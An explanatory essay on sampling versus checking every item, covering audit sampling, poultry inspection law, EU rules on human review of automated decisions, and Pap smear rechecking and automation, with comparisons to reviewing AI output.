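The FRC (2023) announced a review of sampling at seven of the largest audit firms, noting that it had repeatedly found problems with sampling at smaller ones. For the *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, FRC staff compared the seven firms' written methods and looked at working papers from eight inspections. They found no significant deficiencies in the methods, most of which build on a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. When staff entered a £31.5 million balance into each firm's calculator, with a £1.2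 million limit, significant risk and no other evidence, the answers ranged only from 71 to 79 selections, and a confidence factor of 3 gives 79.

The problems were in the values auditors entered into the calculators. Firms require more confidence for riskier balances, and the required levels vary widely. The last column shows roughly what each level would mean for the £10 million ledger if all the assurance came from the sample.

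| Auditor's risk rating | Confidence the firms require | Selections |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 77–100 |
| High | 80–90% | 54–77 |
| Medium | 70% | 40 |
| Low | 33–50% | 13–23 |

At 33% confidence, a ledger overstated by the full £300,000 would pass about two times in three. That may be reasonable if the auditor has good grounds for thinking a misstatement unlikely, but the conclusion then depends more on those grounds than on the sample. The FRC found that auditors recorded their grounds poorly. When they relied on assurance from other tests, they usually gave no explanation. Some overestimated that assurance and so selected too few items to reach a conclusion. In two cases, auditors tested more items than they needed to.

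The review's example of combining evidence is questionable. In it, a balance needs 90% confidence, and the auditor gets 60% from testing controls and 30% from the sample. If these figures are probabilities, they can't simply be added. Controls testing that misses a misstatement 40% of the time and a sample that misses it 70% of the time would both miss it 28% of the time, which gives 72% confidence. To reach 90%, the sample would have to provide 75% confidence, which means about 46 selections from the £10 million ledger instead of 12. The example may simplify what the firms' calculators do.

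Some auditors picked a sample haphazardly, without any structured method, but recorded it as random. Haphazard selection makes bias more likely and the projected error less reliable. Other auditors checked every item above 50% of performance materiality without explaining why they chose 50%. Some firms at first struggled to explain how their tools followed from the underlying statistics, often because colleagues had built the models long ago.

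The FRC's inspections can't show how common these faults are across the profession, because inspectors choose audits according to risk. In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025), the FRC warns readers not to extrapolate the results to all of a firm's audits.

Some of the seven firms want to sample less, because software can now analyse all of a client's transactions. One expected sampling to become a last resort. Others doubted that their clients' data were good enough for this.

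### Who pays when the audit misses a fraud

In English law, an auditor who misses a fraud is liable only if the company shows that the auditor fell short of reasonable skill and care, and that this caused its loss. Going Concern's *#TBT* quotes the best-known statement of the duty, from an 1896 judgment in which the judge called the auditor "a watchdog not a bloodhound". The Supreme Court of Canada similarly found that auditors weren't obliged to compare bank deposit slips with the cash book when they had no reason to suspect the cashier, who stole for nearly six years.

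Auditors have to plan for the possibility of fraud, and the FRC has strengthened its fraud standard, as The Accountant's *FRC issues final UK audit standard revisions on fraud and going concern* reports. Sampling is still better suited to finding honest mistakes than fraud, because someone who invents an invoice can also forge the paperwork the auditor will ask to see.

A 2026 case involving a wine investment company shows that an auditor can admit fault and still have to pay little. The company's two directors ran it as a fraud, raising about £4.2 million from investors. Its auditor, Crowe, signed seven unqualified opinions. By the 2018 accounts, almost £3 million was supposedly held by a Bermudan company that turned out to have no bank account. Crowe admitted that it had accepted too little evidence that the money existed. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because this was a single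 balance that Crowe had looked at but not questioned hard enough.

In the High Court's *The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme Limited (In Liquidation) v Crowe UK LLP* (2026), the judge held that Crowe had no duty to report its suspicions directly to shareholders. He found that proper auditing would have given them a 10% chance of saving wine worth £2.85 million, so he valued the claim at £285,000. He deducted selling costs and payments the company had already received in liquidation, then halved the rest because the directors' fraud counted as the company's own fault, leaving an award of £101,965.95. Henschen and Cannon, in *Breach is just the beginning*, put the award at about 1.6% of the amount claimed and report that the company also had to pay most of Crowe's costs, having let an offer of £3.175 million lapse. They also describe a travel company whose auditor admitted breaching its duty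 but paid no damages because the company couldn't prove a loss.

Audit settlements can be large. The hospital group NMC Health collapsed in 2020 after disclosing more than $4 billion of hidden debt, and its administrators sued its auditor, EY. The National (2026) reported that they withdrew the £1.94 billion claim after the trial but before judgment. EY paid £105.5 million without admitting liability, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026). The law firm DAC Beachcroft had hoped for a ruling on how sophisticated a fraud must be before an auditor can miss it without liability, but that question remains unsettled.

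### How far the comparison with AI output holds

Errors in money can cancel out. If a clerk credits a payment to the wrong customer, one balance is too high and another too low, but the total is right. ISA 530 allows an auditor who is testing the total not to count this as a misstatement, although it may matter elsewhere in the audit. If an AI system swaps two patients' test results, the hospital still sends the right number of letters, but each patient gets the other's diagnosis. A reviewer can't offset a wrong diagnosis against a right one, or add diagnoses into a total to compare with a threshold.

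A hospital can still count defective letters, which is closer to how auditors test controls. They check, for example, whether a manager approved each sampled payment, and count the failures. In AS 2315's example, 60 items with no failures are enough to support a failure rate below 5%. At the firms the FRC reviewed, samples ranged from 10 to 60 for a control that operates several times a day. A sample of 25 with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. Auditors can accept this weak a result because a missing approval doesn't usually mean the payment was wrong, and because they have other evidence. A defective letter goes straight to a patient, so the hospital would need a much larger sample than the auditors use.

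Monetary-unit sampling is harder to apply outside financial audits. A ledger shows the most that each invoice can be overstated by before anyone opens it, but nobody can tell which discharge summary contains a dangerous mistake before opening it. The method does suit AI output with a monetary value, such as supplier invoices that an AI system has approved for payment, because the company can decide how much overpayment it will tolerate.

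Responsibility also falls differently in an audit than in a doctor's approval of AI-written letters. Directors prepare the accounts and answer for them, and the auditor adds a second opinion. According to Chambers' *Suspected fraud in audits*, Crowe said in its engagement letter that it reported to the shareholders as a body and accepted no responsibility to anyone else. The judge halved the wine company's damages because its own directors had caused the loss. If a doctor approves 10,000 AI-written letters after reading 299, each of the other 9,701 patients relies on a single letter that nobody has read. A patient who receives the wrong diagnosis usually shares none of the blame.

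## Poultry and biometric identification, where the law requires every item to be checked

Auditors may sample because their opinion covers the accounts as a whole. Some laws instead require a check of every item, and no sample can satisfy them, however large it is or however few defects it contains. The US Department of Agriculture learned this in a long court fight over poultry inspection.

The Poultry Products Inspection Act requires the department's inspectors to carry out "post mortem inspection of the carcass of each bird processed". A parallel law for red meat covers the carcasses of "all" livestock. The poultry law also requires inspectors to be government employees. For decades, inspectors from the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) stood at fixed points on the slaughter line and examined every carcass by sight, touch and smell for tumours, parasites and other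 signs of disease.

### Watching the people who check

By the mid-1990s FSIS wanted to change this, for two reasons. Inspectors can't see, feel or smell salmonella or E. coli, which FSIS considered serious health risks. Plants also had little incentive to remove bad carcasses when a government inspector would do it for them.

FSIS designed a pilot in which plant employees would separate normal carcasses from abnormal ones. Federal inspectors would watch the employees and examine a random sample of the carcasses they had passed. FSIS would then accept the birds because the plant's controls were working, much as an auditor relies partly on a client's controls.

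The inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees, sued in 1998 to keep federal inspection of every carcass. The trial court sided with the Department of Agriculture, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000).

The government argued that federal inspectors inspect a carcass when they watch a plant employee examine it, and that they would see every carcass go past anyway. The court replied that to inspect something, in the ordinary sense, is to appraise it critically, and compared the government's argument to calling umpires pitchers because they watch others throw baseballs. It concluded that inspectors in the pilot were "inspecting people not carcasses", although Congress had left it to them to decide whether each carcass was fit to eat.

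The department also pointed out that neither law defines "inspection", since courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The court held that an undefined word takes its ordinary meaning, and that the meaning here was clear. Its reasoning did not depend on how many bad carcasses the pilot let through, so even a perfect sample would not have changed the outcome.

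### An inspector back on the line

FSIS redesigned the pilot in September 2000, while the case was back in the trial court. Plant employees still gutted, sorted, washed and trimmed the chickens. A federal "carcass inspector" now examined every bird at the end of each line before it went into the chiller, while a second inspector took samples and monitored the plant's controls. In hog plants, federal inspectors examined the head, organs and carcass of every animal at up to three points.

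The union objected that a look at the end of the line was not the close, critical appraisal the court had described. In *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002), Judge Raymond Randolph again wrote for the D.C. Circuit, which let the redesign stand. He explained that a law can be clear on one question and unclear on another, using the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly keeps out cars but is less clear about roller skates. The poultry law likewise plainly requires a federal inspector to examine the carcass, but it is less clear about how thorough the examination must be. The new pilot met the basic requirement. A later case on hog inspection, *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue*, quotes the court's finding that federal inspectors would inspect all the carcasses, heads and organs "as the statute demands".

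In *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now*, the union AFGE took some comfort from the judges' warning that their ruling might not predict how courts would treat a permanent version of the model.

Others thought the inspector at the end of the line was mainly symbolic. Public Citizen's *Court Ruling on New Meat Inspection Program Is Huge Setback* quotes a critic, Felicia Nestor, as saying that the inspectors could see only the backs of the birds and so missed most faecal contamination. If she was right, the redesign met the literal requirement of the law but did little to protect people who ate the chicken.

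### What the pilot's numbers could support

The statistical case for the pilot was weak too. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in *Food Safety* (2001). The plants had volunteered, and only 11 of the country's 186 young-chicken plants had completed both phases. GAO estimated that FSIS would have needed 125 randomly chosen plants to generalise to all of them. The pilot had no control group, and many plants added antimicrobial rinses while it ran, so nobody could tell whether a change in results came from the inspectors or the rinses.

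The old system's record was not good either. Before the switch, a contractor's vets examined about 2,000 randomly chosen carcasses that had passed federal inspection at each of 16 plants. FSIS ranked the plants from best to worst, and at the twelfth, 1.5% of the carcasses had visible faecal contamination. A line running at 91 birds a minute, the usual speed then, handles over 43,000 in a shift, so at that contamination rate about 650 contaminated birds would have passed inspection per shift.

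In the redesigned pilot, the second inspector randomly picked 80 carcasses per line per shift. If all 80 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is about 3.7%, or roughly 1,600 birds in the shift. One shift's sample is therefore too small to show that the line is working well.

The sample also can't remove rare diseased birds. At the twelfth-ranked plant, 0.05% of the carcasses that inspectors had passed showed signs of infection such as blood poisoning, or about one of the 2,000 examined. If that was the true rate, a shift of 43,000 birds would include about 21 like this, and a sample of 80 would contain at least one of them only 4% of the time. Someone has to look at every bird to have a chance of removing them all. This is the best practical argument for the law's wording, but its strength depends on how well each bird is inspected.

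GAO recommended that Congress give the department clear authority to change its inspection system, because lawsuits would otherwise continue. Australia and Canada had already adopted similar systems in which trained plant employees do the sorting and government staff oversee them. Australia's licensed plant employees had about 600 hours of training and had to pass an exam, while the US pilot didn't require any training.

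### 0.43 seconds per bird

FSIS's final rule, *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), made the redesigned pilot's approach a permanent option for plants that slaughter young chickens or turkeys. Plant employees sort the birds, and one federal inspector per line examines each carcass before it enters the chiller. The union, AFGE, sued again that October, and its *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2014) opens with the duty to inspect each bird. A consumer group's challenge failed in 2015 because the courts held that the group had no standing to sue, so they did not rule on whether the inspections were adequate.

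The 2014 rule set a maximum speed of 140 chickens a minute, which gives the inspector 0.43 seconds for each. At that speed, 67,200 birds pass the inspector in an eight-hour shift. The older system allowed the same top speed but divided the birds among four inspectors.

| Arrangement | Birds per minute for each inspector | Time per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, four inspectors on a line | 35 | 1.7 seconds |
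| 2014 system, one inspector on a line | 140 | 0.43 seconds |
| Plants with a waiver, and the 2026 proposal | 175 | 0.34 seconds |

FSIS defends the higher speed by arguing that inspectors now do a different task. Inspectors on the older lines had to find defects and tell employees how to correct them. Under the 2014 system, they see birds that employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed, so most should pass. This reasonably explains why the job goes faster, but it also means that the inspection depends heavily on the employees' work, which is close to the arrangement the court rejected in 2000.

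FSIS had proposed a limit of 175, but public comments persuaded it to gather more evidence first. It let the 20 chicken plants from the pilot continue at up to 175 under waivers, and in 2018 it opened waivers to other plants with good records. By 2024, plants with waivers produced a third of the country's young chickens. FSIS may waive its own regulations to test new methods if the waiver doesn't conflict with the Act, so it can waive the speed limit but not the inspection of each bird. Utah's prescribing pilots, by contrast, rely on waivers of licensing law itself.

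In February 2026, FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* proposed raising the general limit from 140 to 175 birds per minute for chickens and from 55 to 60 for turkeys. Comments closed on 20 April 2026, and the 140 limit stays in force for plants without a waiver until a final rule changes it. The proposal defines the maximum line speed as the speed at which an inspector can effectively examine the carcasses, and the inspector in charge could still slow a line when carcass-by-carcass inspection wasn't possible. Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reports that unions expect more injuries among plant workers. FSIS cites a study it commissioned that found no link between faster lines and muscle and joint disorders, and says that it has no authority over plant workers' safety.

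For food safety, FSIS relies largely on a study of 97 plants from July 2018 to July 2019. Salmonella and violations of food safety rules were not significantly more common at plants with waivers. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a plant needed a good salmonella record to get a waiver. Several waiver plants also ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute, so the study tells us less about 175 birds a minute. The study measured how well the plants controlled contamination, not how much an inspector can see in a third of a second.

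### The samples that run alongside

Under the 2014 system, FSIS still samples birds in addition to having an inspector look at each one. Away from the line, inspectors examine sets of 10 birds for visible faecal contamination, signs of blood poisoning and persistent trimming defects. Ten clean birds give an upper bound of 26% on the defect rate, so a single set is weak evidence and the checks are useful mainly as a series.

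Sampling matters most for bacteria, because inspectors can't see them. Plants with waivers must test carcasses for salmonella at least weekly and for total bacteria daily, and send the results to FSIS, which also takes its own salmonella samples. If more than 9.8% of a plant's salmonella tests over 52 weeks are positive, FSIS checks that the plant has looked for the cause and corrected it. A plant that tests once a week meets this standard with five positives in a year but not with six. Five positives out of 52 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, so meeting the standard doesn't guarantee much about a particular bird.

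The poultry law requires a visual check, even though the bacteria that worried FSIS are invisible. Sampling can measure those bacteria. In 2000, FSIS wanted to move its inspectors to where they might prevent more illness, but the court's reading of the law limited how far it could go. Unless Congress changes the wording, even better sampling can only supplement the visual check, not replace it.

### Two people for each face match

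Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets an item-by-item rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo.

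The duty applies to the matches someone wants to act on, not to every face the system scans. Suppose a football club has legal permission to compare 100,000 spectators with a list of banned supporters. The system correctly flags five people and wrongly flags one spectator in 10,000, or ten people. If two people each spend five minutes on every match, checking all 15 takes two and a half hours of staff time, whereas a poultry inspector sees 15 birds in about six seconds.

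A sample would also be misleading here. The system is wrong about only 0.01% of the spectators who aren't banned, so a random sample of 299 spectators would almost certainly contain no wrongly flagged ones. Yet ten of the 15 people whom stewards would stop are innocent. Having two people carefully check each match might protect them, which a low average error rate across all the scans doesn't do. The club could still use a sample to estimate how many banned supporters the system failed to flag, because the two checkers never see those cases.

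Article 14(5) does not allow matches to be approved by sample, but it exempts police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two separate checks where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. These authorities are likely to be among the main users of the technology, so the exemption could cover much of its use. It removes only the two-person check, and the Act's general requirements for human oversight still apply. When police search recorded footage, for example, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

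The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems, so there is no record yet of how the checks work in practice. They could become a formality even at low volume. The Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two checkers, and suggests that an automatic log of each verification could be enough. A log can show that two people pressed "confirm", but not how long they compared the faces. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, both would confirm only one in 100 if their errors were independent, but two people looking at the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistake.

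### Decisions about people under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much more than face matching. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice treat this as a general ban with exceptions, so it applies even if the person hasn't objected.

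The right belongs to each person, so reviewing a sample does not avoid the ban. If software decides 10,000 loan applications and a loan officer carefully reviews 299 of them, the other 9,701 applicants have still had a decision based solely on automated processing, even if the sample contained no errors.

Having someone approve every application may not be enough either. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without any influence on it doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part when it deactivated several drivers' accounts.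 Later that year, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

European law is stricter than American poultry law. The D.C. Circuit required a federal inspector to examine each carcass but left the department considerable freedom over how. Under Article 22, a lender must be able to show that the human review could have changed the result. An officer who handles 10,000 applications in a 160-hour month has less than a minute for each. That might be enough for an obvious approval, but it would be hard to call it a meaningful review of a borderline refusal. Reviewing each application properly might take 20 minutes, or over 3,300 hours for all 10,000.

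Sampling can be used under the exceptions, which let a company rely on automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the company must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It doesn't have to review every decision beforehand, so it can check a random sample to measure the error rate and find out whether some groups fare worse. The lender could then let software decide all 10,000 applications and have people review 299 of them, which would take about 100 hours. Applicants who were wrongly refused could ask for a person to look again, but only if they suspected a mistake.

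## Pap smears, where a tenth are rechecked and a machine was allowed to clear slides alone

The laws on poultry and face matches require a person to look at every item. US rules on Pap smears also require a trained person to read each slide, and then require a second reading of a tenth of the slides that the first reader called negative. But in 1998 the FDA approved a machine that could clear up to a quarter of a laboratory's slides without anyone reading them.

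A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. The laboratory stains the cells on a glass slide, and a cytotechnologist, a specialist in recognising abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope for cancer or changes that may lead to it. A slide can hold 100,000 cells, of which only a handful may be abnormal, and most slides have none. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, an audit of Poland's screening programme, found that 2.6% of about 3.06 million smears between 2010 and 2013 were abnormal.

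A cytotechnologist who misses an abnormal slide usually gets no sign of it, because the woman receives a normal result and the disease may take years to show. The Polish audit identified 613 negative smears from women who turned out to have invasive cancer. Experts did not reread the slides until 2018 to 2021, and laboratories refused or were unable to hand over about 30% of them. Rereading can't help when the smear picked up no abnormal cells.

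### A limit of 100 slides a day

In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in the Wall Street Journal that some high-volume laboratories missed cancers and paid cytotechnologists by the slide, which rewarded speed. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, and the detailed rules came in 1992.

Under the current federal rules, 42 CFR 493.1274, nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work. Those 100 must be spread over at least eight hours, which works out at 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who screens for four hours may read 50. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. The technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, sets a personal limit for each screener, based partly on how often rechecks find errors in that person's work, and reassesses it at least every six months. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed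 Revisions* (2026), a set of proposed laboratory standards for New York State, includes a lower limit of 80 slides a day for cervical smears.

CLIA sets a minimum for the reviewer time per item in Naito's inequality. The poultry rules also set one by capping line speed, but it is only 0.43 seconds a bird.

The technical supervisor must confirm every slide that the cytotechnologist finds abnormal, and sign the report. The same applies to slides with inflammation or healing that might be mistaken for something worse. A negative report can go out on the cytotechnologist's reading alone. The most senior review therefore goes mainly to slides already flagged, and an abnormality the cytotechnologist misses is likely to be reported as negative unless the recheck catches it.

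### What rechecking a tenth finds

Laboratories must recheck at least 10% of the cervical cases that their cytotechnologists call negative. They choose cases at random, include some from women with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer, and finish the recheck before reporting those cases. The second reader must be a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist, and the first reader shouldn't know which slides are in the sample.

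Suppose a laboratory calls 50,000 slides negative in a year, but 500 of them are abnormal (false negatives). A random recheck of 5,000 slides will include about 50 of the false negatives. If the second readers catch 80% of those, the laboratory corrects about 40 results and sends out about 460 wrong ones.

The 80% assumption may be generous. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a 2024 decision on an AI reading aid, describes a trial in which teams using ordinary microscopes called abnormal slides negative in 9.9% of readings. The abnormal slides a second reader needs to catch have already been missed once, so they are presumably harder than average. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* reports estimates that cytology detects from about 30% to 87% of abnormal cases, though the misses in such studies can include smears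 that didn't pick up the abnormal cells as well as slides that readers got wrong.

The recheck measures a whole laboratory's error rate reasonably well but an individual's poorly. Finding 40 errors in 5,000 slides gives a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% range of about 0.6% to 1.1%, plus whatever the second readers missed. If ten cytotechnologists share the work equally, each has only about 250 slides rechecked in the six months between the supervisor's required reviews of their workload limits. With so few slides, the supervisor will regularly confuse a cytotechnologist who has an average 1% error rate with one who has twice that rate. Even if the second readers catch everything, the first will have five or more errors in the sample about 11% of the time, and the second will have two or fewer about 12% of the time.

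The rule also has no acceptance number, the most defects a factory buyer will allow in a sample before rejecting the lot. A laboratory that finds many errors in its recheck doesn't have to reread the other 90%. It must compare each reader's results with the laboratory's overall figures, record the reasons for any discrepancy and take corrective action "if appropriate".

Including higher-risk women in the recheck improves the odds of finding errors. Suppose 5,000 of the laboratory's 50,000 negatives come from such women and contain 200 of the 500 errors. If the laboratory takes half of its 5,000 rechecks from this group and half from everyone else, it will sample about 117 errors, compared with about 50 in a simple random sample. This is called a stratified sample because the laboratory samples each group separately. Dividing 117 by 5,000 would give an error rate of 2.3%, more than twice the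 true rate of 1%, so the laboratory has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all negatives to estimate the overall rate.

CLIA also requires laboratories to recheck past smears that are more likely to have been misread. When a woman's smear shows cancer or a high-grade lesion (the kind of change most likely to become cancer), the laboratory must reread all her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report. This check probably finds more errors per slide read than the random recheck, but only after the woman has gone without treatment.

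### Sixty seconds for every slide

British laboratories instead gave every negative slide a quick second look. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, traces this "rapid re-screening" to a 1995 proposal. Its advocates recommended rereading all negative and inadequate slides for 60 seconds each, rather than 10% of the negatives at normal speed, because studies had shown the quick method to be as sensitive in preventing false negatives. By 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England were using it.

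Being "as sensitive" as a 10% recheck is an easy standard to meet. In the example above, rechecking 5,000 slides at the legal maximum pace takes 400 hours and catches 40 errors. Looking at all 50,000 slides for one minute each takes 833 hours. This finds more errors in total if it catches more than 8% of them, and more errors per hour if it catches more than about 17%. If it caught 30%, the laboratory would correct 150 results instead of 40.

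The weakness is that nobody knows the catch rate in advance, and a tired reader can get through a slide in a minute without seeing much. Reading times varied between the Welsh laboratories until the national programme standardised the method. At least two of the laboratories tested their readers by mixing in slides with known abnormalities. Suppose a laboratory plants 20 such slides and the readers catch 8. That suggests a catch rate of 40%, so if the quick look found 150 errors, there were probably about 375 to begin with. With only 20 planted slides, though, the catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%, and the total anywhere from about 235 to 785. A useful estimate would require a few hundred planted slides. The same method should work for people checking AI output, provided that the planted errors resemble the real ones.

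A quick reading can also come first. Over 16 months, cytotechnologists at McGill University's laboratory in Montreal spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears, in sets of about 20, before the full screening. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how the laboratory used these readings to work out how many abnormal slides each cytotechnologist and the laboratory detected. If the quick reader found an abnormality that the full screener missed, the miss counted against the full screening. The laboratory left out high-risk women because a pathologist always reviewed their slides, even the negative ones.

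### A machine that chose the slides

Random selection wastes most of the second reader's time on normal slides. In September 1995 the FDA approved NeoPath's AutoPap for use in rechecking, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief* (1996). The machine scanned slides and gave higher scores to those more likely to be abnormal, so laboratories could recheck the most suspicious ones.

A 1999 laboratory study, *Does Use of the AutoPap Assisted Primary Screener Improve Cytologic Diagnosis?*, shows how well a later version ranked slides. It covered 3,840 smears, of which 313 turned out to be abnormal. The machine sorted the smears into five ranks:

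| Rank | Abnormal smears | Share of all abnormal smears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most suspicious) | 181 | 58% |
| 2 | 61 | 19% |
| 3 | 38 | 12% |
| 4 | 19 | 6% |
| 5 (least suspicious) | 14 | 4% |

If each rank held a fifth of the smears, rereading the first rank would cover 58% of the abnormal ones, against 20% for a random fifth. The gain is probably smaller for the slides that matter in a recheck, the ones a person has already missed. People tend to miss slides with few or very small abnormal cells, and a machine may well have trouble with them too. In *AutoPap System Performance in Screening for Low Prevalence and Small Cell Abnormalities*, Lee, Wilhelm and colleagues (1997) set out to show that the score still worked on such slides, using data that included a study of about 13,000 slides.

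The bottom two ranks contained no high-grade lesions. By the rule of three, that supports a claim that fewer than about 0.2% of such slides contain one. But those ranks did contain 33 milder abnormalities, which a laboratory would have missed if it had filed the slides unread.

### Filing a quarter of the slides unread

NeoPath also wanted to use the bottom of the ranking, so in June 1996 it applied for approval of the AutoPap as a primary screener, which would clear some slides as normal before anyone had looked at them. Clinica's *Machine vision proposed for primary Pap screening* reported that the company had to ask a second time. In January 1998 the FDA's advisory panel reviewed additional data and voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA approved the new use on 5 May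 1998, according to the record for *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*.

The approval allowed laboratories to file up to 25% of successfully processed slides with "no further review". In return, the machine had to pick out at least 15% for a second manual reading, according to a later FDA approval text reproduced by PubAnnotation. People still screened the slides that the machine didn't file.

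The trial compared this arrangement with what laboratories were already doing. In the trial described by Wilbur, Prey, Miller and colleagues (1998) in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, slides first went through the normal routine of screening by a cytotechnologist and a random 10% recheck, and then through the AutoPap. Because people had already read the slides that the machine would have filed, the researchers could look for abnormal ones among them. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the trial covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, and that the AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives.

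The FDA accepted evidence that the whole arrangement, with a quarter of slides unread and the most suspicious ones read twice, did better than existing practice, without asking whether the machine was as good as a careful person on each slide it filed. I think this was the right comparison, because existing practice also let errors through, and a cytotechnologist with fewer obviously normal slides to read can spend longer on the others.

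It leaves the filed slides less well tested than the trial's size suggests. A quarter of 25,000 slides is 6,250. Even if none of those had contained a high-grade lesion, the upper bound on the rate of such lesions would be about one in 2,100. A laboratory that files 25,000 slides a year could therefore miss up to 12 lesions annually without contradicting the trial. The true number is probably much lower, but the trial couldn't show that.

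There are few ongoing checks here too. The federal 10% recheck covers cases that a qualified person has interpreted as negative, so as written it doesn't apply to slides that nobody has interpreted. The 15% second reading covers slides at the opposite end of the ranking. To find out whether the machine was still filing the right slides, a laboratory would have to draw its own random sample from the filed ones. Reading 299 a month would total 3,588 in a year, enough to support a claim that under 0.1% of filed slides were abnormal, if every slide in the sample was normal.

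The AutoPap had a firmer legal basis than the poultry pilot because the cytology regulation allows for automated devices. Laboratories that use them must follow the manufacturer's instructions and other applicable requirements.

### What became of "no further review"

The AutoPap let laboratories leave up to a quarter of slides unread, but it cut the total number of readings by at most about 18%. For every 1,000 slides, the old routine required 1,000 first readings and about 97 rechecks, or about 1,097 readings in all. With the AutoPap, laboratories needed at least 750 first readings and at least 150 second readings, or at least 900 in all. This comparison leaves out the cost of the machine.

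The most widely adopted automated system, the ThinPrep Imaging System, finds the areas of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells and moves the microscope to them, so a cytotechnologist still looks at part of every slide. The FDA approved it for "assisting" in primary screening, as quoted in Innolitics' *ThinPrep Imaging System*.

"No further review" got a second chance in Britain with the AutoPap's successor, which the medical technology company Becton Dickinson sold as the FocalPoint. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues ran a large trial called MAVARIC, which randomly assigned slides to manual or automation-assisted reading and also assessed how reliable the category was. The English screening authority then approved use of the category on the trial's recommendation, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies All Clear Samples*, which was reporting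 an announcement by Source BioScience, a diagnostics company. England and Wales carried out over 3.6 million tests in 2009/10, so letting the machine clear a quarter of them would have spared people from reading some 900,000 slides.

A change in the screening test then removed most of the slides. British programmes now test first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and read a smear only if the virus is present. Women with the virus are much more likely to have abnormal cells, so a machine has fewer obviously normal slides to clear. The US is moving in the same direction more slowly. Hologic, which now owns the ThinPrep system, announced in 2026 that the FDA had approved its HPV test for screening without a smear, but the company still recommends doing both tests.

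### AI that shows a person where to look

On 31 January 2024 the FDA authorised the first AI system for reading Pap smears, Hologic's Genius. It was still the only device in its class in 2026, according to Innolitics' *Digital Cervical Cytology Slide Imaging System With Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*. The Genius doesn't clear any slides by itself. It scans each slide and displays an image of the whole slide next to a gallery of 30 images of the cells most useful for a diagnosis. The reader can request more images, must view the entire gallery before deciding, and must go back to the glass slide when in doubt. A pathologist reviews the abnormal cases. Hologic has to keep the algorithm locked, so it can't keep learning after the FDA has tested it.

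Each case read this way counts as half a slide towards the CLIA limit, so a cytotechnologist can read up to 200 cases a day. That leaves an average of 2.4 minutes each. The FDA allowed this partly because the 12 cytotechnologists in Hologic's trial worked quickly, with median times of 46 to 148 seconds, and those who took longer weren't noticeably more accurate. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest effect of speed on accuracy.

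The trial covered 1,994 slides from four laboratories. Three teams at each laboratory read all of its slides by microscope, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, then with the Genius, and a separate panel decided the correct diagnosis. This table gives the share of high-grade lesions and cancers that the teams identified as such (or as unreadable slides needing a repeat):

| Laboratory | By microscope | With the Genius |
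|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| All four | 74.0% | 81.5% |

The overall gain comes almost entirely from laboratory 3, whose teams did badly by microscope. Without it, the other three laboratories score 80.1% by microscope and 80.7% with the Genius. The most accurate laboratory did worse with the Genius. The AI seems to have brought weak readers up to a decent standard, but it may have held back strong ones by steering them towards the gallery. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports a similar gain for weaker readers in a trial in China, where AI raised sensitivity from 71.3% to 85.7% among four cytopathologists who were not experts.

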